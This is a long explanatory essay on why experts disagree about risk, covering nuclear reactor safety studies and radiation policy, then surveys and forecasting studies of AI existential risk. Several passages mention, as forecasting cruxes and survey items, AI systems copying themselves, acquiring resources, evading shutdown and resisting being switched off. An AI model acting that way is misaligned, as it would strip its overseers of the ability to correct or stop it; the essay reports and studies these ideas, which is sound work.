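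Congress also weakened the companies' incentive to pay for safety. A 1957 law capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, with the government covering most of it, while the unpublished update put possible property damage at $17 billion. Suppose that a safety measure costs $1 million a year and removes a 1 in 5,000 yearly risk of an accident that severe. Preventing $17 billion in damage at those odds is worth $3.4 million a year, so the company's neighbours would want the measure. The company would lose far less in an accident, even counting its wrecked reactor. If its total loss were $1.5 billion, the measure would save it an average of only $300,000 a year, so it could agree with its neighbours about the risk and still oppose the measure.

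Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a study to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the study, and the NRC published it in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study. His team had no meltdowns to count, so they broke the accident down into smaller failures that engineers had some experience of.

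They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, joining them with "and" and "or". For example, when a reactor has two emergency pumps and needs only one, cooling fails if pump A and pump B fail. If each pump fails one time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in a million. But if one pump failure in 100 has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire, both will fail about one time in 100,000, roughly ten times as often.

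The team used many such figures to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, give or take a factor of five. The 1975 press release, which Hendrie (1979) quoted to Congress as the NRC's chairman, called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". It also put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged these conclusions, and a congressional committee chairman complained about the study's executive summary. The NRC responded by appointing a group to review the study.

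### What critics and defenders agreed on

The review was close to an adversarial collaboration, which is research done jointly by people who disagree. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired a group of seven that included past critics and defenders of the study. One member worked for the electricity companies' research institute, and another, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, had criticised official claims about reactor safety.

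In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the fault-tree method sound but found serious flaws in how Rasmussen's team had applied it. They couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty.

One example from Lewis and colleagues concerns control rods, which shut a reactor down. Rasmussen's team estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, when each fails one time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the answer is one in a trillion. If one failure in 100 affects all the rods, it is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean, one in a billion, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would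 have given about one in two million, 500 times as high, and the team had no good reason to prefer one method to the other.

Real failures were a better guide where they existed. A test at a German reactor had shown that its shutdown system was not working. From this one failure in 659 reactor-years, the NRC's staff calculated that such systems would fail four to five times as often as the study had estimated.

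The errors didn't all favour the industry. The study gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which made reactors look more dangerous. It also smoothed some figures in a way that raised the estimated risk, and Lewis and colleagues remarked that there would have been an outcry if the same procedure had lowered it. In a footnote, von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than the limit set by experience.

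The group also said that the controversy had harmed peer review. Useful criticisms were lost among comments that contained no analysis or evidence, and some NRC staff had become so defensive that they stuck to calculations they should have abandoned long before.

On 18 January 1979, the NRC accepted the findings and changed its position in response to this evidence. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough. A few days later, the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* described the decision as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear power. But the reviewers had found only that nobody knew the risk with much precision, not that reactors were more dangerous than the study claimed.

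### Why a clean record proved so little

Experience could not fill the gap. Suppose that reactors have run for 400 reactor-years without a meltdown, where one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. If the yearly meltdown rate is m, the probability of such a record is

$$e^{-400m}$$

| Meltdowns per reactor-year | Probability of 400 reactor-years without one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 20,000 | 98% |
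| 1 in 1,000 | 67% |
| 1 in 133 | 5% |

The record is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 133, but only weak evidence for choosing between the other two. If those two were the only possibilities, someone who began 90% confident in the lower rate would move to 93%, and someone who began at 10% would move to 14%. It would take about 3,150 clean reactor-years to make the record 20 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. The roughly 70 reactors then operating in the United States would need 45 years to accumulate that many.

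An accident is much more informative. One meltdown in 400 reactor-years is almost 14 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Seeing one would reduce the first person's confidence in the lower rate from 90% to about 40%.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained away, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but very little radiation escaped. The roughly two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 0.001 rem, less than 1% of what Americans typically receive from natural sources in a year.

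The accident should have led both sides to raise their estimates of the meltdown rate. But supporters of nuclear power could point out that the containment had held and nobody had died, and opponents that officials had presented such accidents as extremely unlikely. Both were right, because safety depends on how often cores melt and how much harm follows.

The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to both. After a similar valve stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had urged the company in writing to tell operators not to turn off emergency cooling too soon. The advice never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. In this respect the accident fits the evidence reading well, since useful information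 existed and the people who needed it didn't have it.

Afterwards the industry improved training and control rooms, and the NRC expanded its use of resident inspectors, whose role is somewhat like that of independent assessors inside AI companies. These changes also made the old record a poorer guide to current risk. The world's reactors have now run for more than 20,000 reactor-years, and accidents have destroyed five large cores, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 7,000. But people can still argue about whether an accident in a Soviet design is evidence about American reactors, or whether old plants are as safe as new ones.

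### The same data with different curves

The dispute over low doses of radiation was even harder to settle. In the late 1960s, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a laboratory funded by the Atomic Energy Commission, began arguing that the permitted public dose could cause thousands of cancer deaths a year. Calabrese, a toxicologist who rejects the usual model of low-dose risk, writes that Gofman's 1970 Senate testimony led to the first National Academy of Sciences committee on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiation (BEIR).

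Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, and it is clearest for those who received large doses. To estimate the effect of small doses, scientists have to choose a curve relating dose to risk. In the linear no-threshold model, the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, down to zero. In a quadratic model, it is proportional to the square of the dose. A linear-quadratic model combines the two. Suppose scientists fit all three to the same finding, that 100 rem raises a person's chance of dying from cancer by 10 percentage points.

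| Model | Extra deaths if 100,000 people each receive 1 rem |
| --- | --- |
| Linear no-threshold | 100 |
| Linear-quadratic, with equal parts at 100 rem | about 50 |
| Quadratic | 1 |

About 20,000 of these 100,000 people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would typically shift that number by about 125. So even a perfect lifelong study of them couldn't reliably distinguish between the models.

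The third BEIR committee split over this choice. In May 1979 its chairman, Edward Radford, presented estimates based on the linear model, while another member, Harald Rossi, argued for much lower ones. The final version of the report, *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (National Academy of Sciences, 1980), preferred the linear-quadratic model, and both men dissented. Fabrikant, also a committee member, wrote in *The BEIR-III Report and Its Implications for Radiation Protection and Public Health* (1980) that the dispute was over assumptions and interpretation, not the data. He added that estimates of low-dose risk seemed to depend more on the assumed curve than on the available studies of people.

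Later research has narrowed the dispute. Beyea reports that the bomb-survivor data fit the linear model even below 10 rem, which is about 40 years of natural radiation for an average American. He also cites three studies suggesting that doses spread over time are no less dangerous than the same doses received at once. But strong dissent remains about the smallest doses, which matter a great deal when millions of people receive them. UN agencies projected up to 4,000 deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. Cardis and colleagues (2006) included the small doses received across the rest of Europe and projected about 16,000 deaths by 2065.

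### A new policy on radiation

US rules cap radiation doses and also require companies to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This principle follows from the linear model, in which every reduction in dose prevents some harm. On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both the model and the principle, as part of a plan to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order said the model lacked a "sound scientific basis".

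In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed changing its radiation protection policy even though it had found no suitable alternative to the linear model, which assumes that any dose of radiation carries some risk. The proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, cites an analysis concluding that if a safe threshold exists, it is no higher than 1 rem, well below the 5 rem a worker may receive in a year.

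The proposal keeps the standard dose limits but replaces ALARA with a list of actions that companies must take as doses approach those limits. It would also let companies apply for higher dose limits for the public in particular cases. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, calls the proposal the most significant revision since 1991. AIP reported that the NRC planned to issue final rules in November 2026.

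In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the linear model and ALARA, explaining that ALARA required only reasonable measures. It still describes ALARA that way, but now says the principle has in practice pushed companies to spend too much on tiny dose reductions. That may be right, since many companies spend far more to avoid a given dose than its value in the NRC's own guidance. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the proposed change removes ambiguity without lowering safety standards (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the agency is weakening protection while confirming the science behind it.

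Those two positions are compatible, because people can accept the linear model and still disagree about how much to spend to avoid a very small risk. The NRC expects the rule to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is very little for an industry whose newest US plant cost more than $30 billion. Companies that want to build small new reactors may gain more, because Nieh expects clearer rules to let them move faster.

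### Why experts and the public divided

In *Disputes Between Experts* (1973), the sociologist Allan Mazur compared the dispute over nuclear power with one over adding fluoride to drinking water and found that experts argued in similar ways despite the different subjects. They started from different premises and interpreted ambiguous data in favour of their own side. Mazur later supported procedures in which opposing experts would identify the facts they agreed on and leave value judgements to others. The Lewis review did roughly this. It produced agreement about the method and the size of the errors, but the data were insufficient for a reliable estimate of the risk.

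Many members of the public also disagreed with experts because of how many deaths they expected in a nuclear disaster. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. Both lay groups estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, but they expected enormous losses in a disastrous year.

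Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that lay people care about whether a danger is dreaded, unfamiliar or involuntary, while experts mostly think about expected deaths. If so, better mortality statistics won't end the disagreement. But the 1979 study he drew on included only 15 experts. People may also dread nuclear accidents partly because they are mistaken about how many deaths one would cause.

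Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter surveyed scientists, journalists and other influential Americans for *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (1987). They found that energy specialists were much more confident in nuclear safety than journalists were, and that people with left-wing views were more likely to see danger. They concluded that nuclear power was a "surrogate issue" for broader criticism of American institutions.

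The correlation between ideology and views on nuclear safety doesn't show which came first. Someone who distrusts companies and government agencies has a reason to doubt their safety estimates, and the Atomic Energy Commission's unpublished study gave people some grounds for that distrust. The specialists had also chosen to work on energy, and many earned a living from it. Faith in technology could have led some people to underestimate the danger, just as ideology may have led others to overestimate it.

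### Can research prolong a dispute?

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that more research can give both sides of a dispute more to argue with. He wrote that nature is complicated enough for different fields to produce sound findings that support different policies, so each side can choose the findings that suit its values. Politicians can also call for further study instead of making a decision. In one of his examples, the government planned to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and years of research on how water moves through the rock increased the uncertainty. Sarewitz recommended that people first settle their differences over values through politics and then use science to pursue the goals they have chosen.

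This describes the low-dose dispute fairly well, since both sides have had respectable scientists for decades, but it fits the cooling dispute less well because experiments answered much of the original question. More uncertainty can also be an improvement. The Lewis review left people less sure about meltdowns than Rasmussen's team had been, only because that team had been overconfident.

Putting values first is also difficult in practice, because people can't decide what to give up for safety until they know roughly how large the danger is. A town might reasonably accept a reactor with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster and refuse one with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

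### Interests on both sides

Reactor makers and electricity companies had billions of dollars at stake, and officials at the Atomic Energy Commission had built careers on nuclear power. Their opponents had interests too. Campaign groups needed donors, and people who lived near plants bore more of the risk than most customers did. Coal and oil companies stood to gain if nuclear power failed. Robert O. Anderson, who ran the oil company Atlantic Richfield, helped fund the founding of Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against reactors, though he was also interested in conservation.

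Private documents show that the Atomic Energy Commission withheld the 1965 accident estimates and that its officials worried about what a safety decision would do to the industry. But the contrast between private beliefs and public statements is weaker than in the tobacco case, because officials who kept quiet about how bad an accident could be may still have believed that one was very unlikely.

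The evidence on whether conclusions followed funding is mixed. No study of reactor safety research is comparable to Barnes and Bero's study of passive smoking reviews. Scientists who depended on the commission's money were among its most effective critics, and the reviewer from the companies' research institute signed the same findings as von Hippel. But the commission's head of reactor development had moved money from safety research to a new type of reactor, which helps explain why the cooling experiments came so late.

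New evidence changed official positions several times, most clearly in January 1979 and after the later cooling tests. Opponents can reasonably say that it took outside pressure to get the evidence examined.

Policy positions also changed because the stakes did. In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists, after decades of criticising the industry, supported temporary financial help for unprofitable reactors that met safety standards, because gas plants would probably replace them and raise carbon emissions. Climate change gave it a reason to keep those reactors open even if it thought accidents were as likely as before. The NRC also dropped ALARA with almost no change in its view of the science, but it was acting on orders from a president who wanted more reactors built.

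## What do studies of experts show about why they disagree on AI risk?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute (2025) reports that 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. The two groups worked together from June to October, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments.

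Hardly any participants changed their minds in response to the arguments about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI. Scott Alexander, among the readers who blamed the format, suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while working on a dozen other questions.

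### Eight weeks on one question

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, this time only on AI risk. This adversarial collaboration was meant to find out why the two sides disagreed. The eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. To find them, the organisers first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the study and has also funded a lot of AI safety research.

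The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Under this definition, a disaster that killed seven billion people wouldn't count if the survivors rebuilt.

The participants argued on an online forum, and each had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The organisers also gave the sceptics extra reading on the case for concern and arranged sessions with specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

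After eight weeks, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times.

The debate caused little of even this small shift. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4's release that March. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one whose estimate changed because of a typing error.

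Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result either. At the end, both sides listed the best arguments for each position, and their lists mostly matched. For example, the sceptics could explain "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being shut down. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right.

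That omission may matter more than it seems, because the sceptics' main argument was the reverse of what was omitted: that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Someone who treats survival as the default multiplies the probabilities of each step towards disaster and gets a tiny number, while someone who treats disaster as the default gets a tiny probability of safety in the same way. More evidence about each step would help, but the two might still disagree about which outcome is the default.

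### How to score a crux

The organisers hoped to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so that people could watch for the answers. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then used these answers and each participant's current estimate of the risk to calculate the risk if the event didn't happen, since the current estimate should be the average of the risks with and without the event, weighted by how likely each case is.

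One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The table shows the answers of the pair whose result was typical, using the study's names for them.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
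| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current chance of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. The study used a compromise of about 22.2%, so the expected gap after the answer arrives is

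$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7$$

That is about one point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which the reduction is 5.35%.

The way the score works partly explains this result, which seems to count strongly against the evidence reading. By Yael's figures, the crux should not narrow the gap at all, because her two possible future estimates must average out at her current 22.9% and Blake's estimate will hardly move either way. By Blake's figures, the gap should shrink by about 1.8 points, almost entirely because Blake thinks the reassuring answer is more likely than Yael does.

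A much better crux is possible in principle. Suppose Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Learning whether that growth had happened would settle nearly all of their dispute. Nobody in the study found a question like that. When participants considered explosive growth by 2070, ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four expected no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

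For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' question was whether superforecasters would become worried.

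This looks like the group loyalty that Kahan described in the climate dispute, although it could also be sensible deference, since someone whose judgement you trust has probably learned something if they change their mind. But the two groups trusted different people, so a change of mind on one side would do little to persuade the other.

### Similar fears, different centuries

The groups were much closer when the study asked about a longer period and a broader set of severe outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

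| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns needn't add up to 100%. Nobody has a track record of forecasting 1,000 years ahead, so these numbers shouldn't be taken too literally. But they show that most of the sceptics thought AI would take longer to become dangerous and that killing everyone would be very hard, not that AI was harmless.

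Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. Yet the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to need humans for a long time, robotics to lag behind, and societies to adopt new technology slowly. The groups already roughly agreed about what AI systems can do, so better evidence about that would not resolve their disagreement over when AI would replace humans as the main force.

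The gap may matter less for policy than it seems to, because people with different estimates can favour the same precaution. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost if the harm it would prevent has at least a 5% chance of happening. If it would prevent all of the severe outcomes in the table before 2100, both the median concerned participant and the median sceptic would favour it. If it would prevent only existential catastrophes, the concerned participant, who put their probability at 20%, would still favour it, but the sceptic, who put it at 0.12%, would not. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

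### Forecasters with little to gain

The study paid participants by the hour, whatever they predicted, so the sceptics had no obvious financial reason to dismiss the danger. If they had wanted to please the funder, they would presumably have become more worried.

So a lasting dispute about AI does not require a financial stake on the sceptical side. The study also fits poorly with a simple version of the view that evidence drives the disagreement, because the sceptics had heard the arguments at length and could repeat them. Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the remaining gap came from general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of humans wiped out many other large animals. These are different priors, so Aumann's theorem doesn't apply.

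Another reader of the institute's summary thought that interests did matter, but for the concerned group rather than the superforecasters. This reader argued that superforecasters would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2% instead of 0.1%, whereas AI safety researchers who are right may be among the most important people in history. That is a fair point about the concerned group, whose careers and sense of purpose depend on the danger being real. But superforecasters also have reputations to protect, which may rest on a habit of betting against dramatic change. The concerned group also shifted further in percentage points, against its supposed interest.

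We can't conclude much from this study about experts in general. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly and could explain their views well, so the size of the initial gap between them doesn't measure how divided the field is. None of the participants ran an AI company.

Eight weeks of discussion is also a limited test, because the participants exchanged arguments but produced little new evidence about AI. Even in academic collaborations that run new experiments, a clear change of mind is not the norm. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave an answer that amounted to "it's complicated".

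### Are the unworried experts uninformed?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives the most direct support for the view that evidence drives the disagreement more than interests do. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, asking how well they knew terms from safety research and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

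People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. One such term was "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

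The relationship is weaker than this comparison suggests. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read safety research and learn its vocabulary than people who find the idea silly. The more worried respondents also knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could equally argue that their worry came from ignorance of engineering.

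Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. Respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random, then rated the statements again. Three were warnings about advanced technology by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

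This is only weak evidence against the ignorance explanation. Five minutes is too little time to learn a field, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so only a large effect would have shown up.

The comparison between professions has similar problems. The table shows average agreement with two of the statements, where 5 means strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
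| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten people out of 111. The group may have been smaller, because the percentages for the different professions fit a total of 86 people better than 111, and the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, as they would be if seven people had answered. Most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also a fellow. People who apply for such a fellowship are likely to be worried about AI risk already.

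About 90% of the people emailed the survey did not reply. Those with strong opinions about AI safety, for or against, may have been more likely to answer, so we can't tell how common each view is among experts.

Industry staff answered much like academics, who usually have less to lose from regulation. If interests were the main cause of scepticism, we would expect a clearer difference between the two groups. The difference of 0.3 on the first statement could easily be chance in a group this small, and on the second statement industry staff were slightly less complacent. The large gap was between safety researchers and everyone else, which could reflect what safety researchers know, what they have at stake, or what kind of person chooses to become one.

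### What the arguments are about

Another approach is to study what experts say in public. Koçak and colleagues, whose comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy appeared earlier, used several language models to analyze everything that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the effects of AI in episodes up to March 2026. The models split each argument into its premises and sorted these into facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one, including arguments by people who had never met.

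The researchers were most interested in root disagreements, which would remain even if the others were resolved. The table compares the share of each kind with the share we would expect if people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often.

| Kind of premise | Expected share of root disagreements | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
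| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

On existential risk, optimists and pessimists mostly agree about what AI is like today but disagree about how it works and where it is going. Optimists often argue that the people who design AI systems can leave out any drive to dominate, while pessimists expect dangerous goals to emerge whether or not anyone intends them. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts, many of them about whether new jobs will replace old ones, as they have before.

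Evidence can settle these kinds of disagreement, at least eventually. But the method could not have detected interests even if they were driving the whole debate. Podcast guests don't usually say that regulation would hurt them financially. A guest with a stake in the outcome would give forecasts and causal arguments like everyone else, and the models would classify them the same way. The researchers say they make no claim about why people argue as they do.

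According to the abstract of the study's original version, the divisions persist "despite shared interests" in avoiding catastrophe. Those interests are shared only in a limited sense. Everyone on the podcast may want humanity to survive, but, like the developer and the bystander in the earlier example, some may have to give up more than others to make survival more likely.

### Do people in industry expect something different?

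The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the same people answer new questions roughly every month. *Introducing LEAP* lists its experts as 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

The four groups of experts made very similar forecasts. The institute compared every pair of groups on each question about the pace of AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, and about 20 would have been by chance even if the groups did not differ at all. Working in industry evidently doesn't make people much more or less optimistic about the technology.

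This counts against the idea that an employer's interests shape everything its staff believe about AI. It is weaker evidence about views of risk, because the questions were about how fast AI would advance and spread, and a stake in AI could bias someone's view of its dangers without biasing their view of how fast it will advance. Only 20 of the industry respondents worked at the five leading companies the institute listed, which is too few to reveal a modest difference. The heads of those companies were much more bullish than the panel, and their motives need to be considered separately.

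### Did fast progress change minds?

AI has advanced quickly since the 2022 tournament, so some of the forecasts can now be scored. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that occurred. Experts gave them about 25%, but they also expected slower progress.

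Newer forecasts look cautious too. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), before the survey closed METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

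The superforecasters of 2022 had little at stake, yet they misjudged how fast AI would improve. Their errors weaken the sceptics' expectation of slow change, but don't show that the concerned experts are right about the danger, because none of these forecasts tested that.

The panel can also show whether people learned from this. In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. When it repeated the question in the 2026 survey, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

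The gap between the groups shrank by about half in nine months, without anyone trying to persuade them. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. For example, their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. The narrowing of the gap is some of the best support for the view that evidence drives the AI dispute more than interests do, since both groups moved in the direction that events suggested and the group that had been more wrong moved further. However, most individuals did not change much, and the question was about AI's importance rather than its dangers.

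The panel's views on danger are harder to compare over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%. These figures don't show experts becoming more worried after years of surprisingly fast progress, but the newer panel draws more widely than the 2022 group, which included specialists in existential risk.

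The new figures suggest that agreement about the pace of AI progress would close only a small part of the gap between the two sides. The experts' estimate is five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow, but in the 2023 collaboration the two sides ended up about 170 times apart. The comparison is rough because the questions were different.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor show how someone can accept that AI's abilities are improving quickly and still reject the alarming conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which transformed society, but expect AI's effects to take decades because people and organisations change slowly. They also argue that benchmarks are a poor measure of AI's usefulness in real work.

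New benchmark records therefore shouldn't change their views much. They should change their minds if companies and governments start handing over important decisions to AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies.

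## Who gains and who loses when people believe AI is dangerous?

Nobody in the 2023 collaboration ran an AI company, and people who do have far more at stake. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, warned that their own systems could endanger humanity and asked for rules. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, suggested that the companies wanted public goodwill, influence over the rules and new capital before selling shares to the public.

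Other critics have long complained of the opposite, that AI companies hide the danger to avoid regulation. Both groups of critics explain what people say by what they stand to gain, so it helps to first identify who would benefit from each belief.

### What each group has at stake

| Group | How belief in the danger could help | How it could hurt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading AI companies | Makes their products look powerful; may bring rules that small rivals can't afford | Delays, liability, bans |
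| Chipmakers | Very little | Fewer sales if development slows; export limits |
| Investors | Protects a stake in an established leader | Lowers the value of a stake in start-ups |
| Makers of open-weight models | Very little | Responsibility for copies they can't recall |
| Academic researchers | Grants for safety research | Limits on research; embarrassment if the fears prove false |
| Safety organisations | Donations, jobs, influence | Lost credibility if the fears prove false |
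| Critics of present harms | More support for regulation in general | Less attention to bias, surveillance and other current problems |
| Workers | Slower automation | Lost pay and shares for those who work in AI |
| Governments | Support for new powers | Slower growth; a weaker position against rival states |

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer can't take it back if someone misuses it. Rules that hold developers responsible for later misuse therefore burden developers of open-weight models most. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made this objection to a California bill while stating that it had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, including open-source ones.

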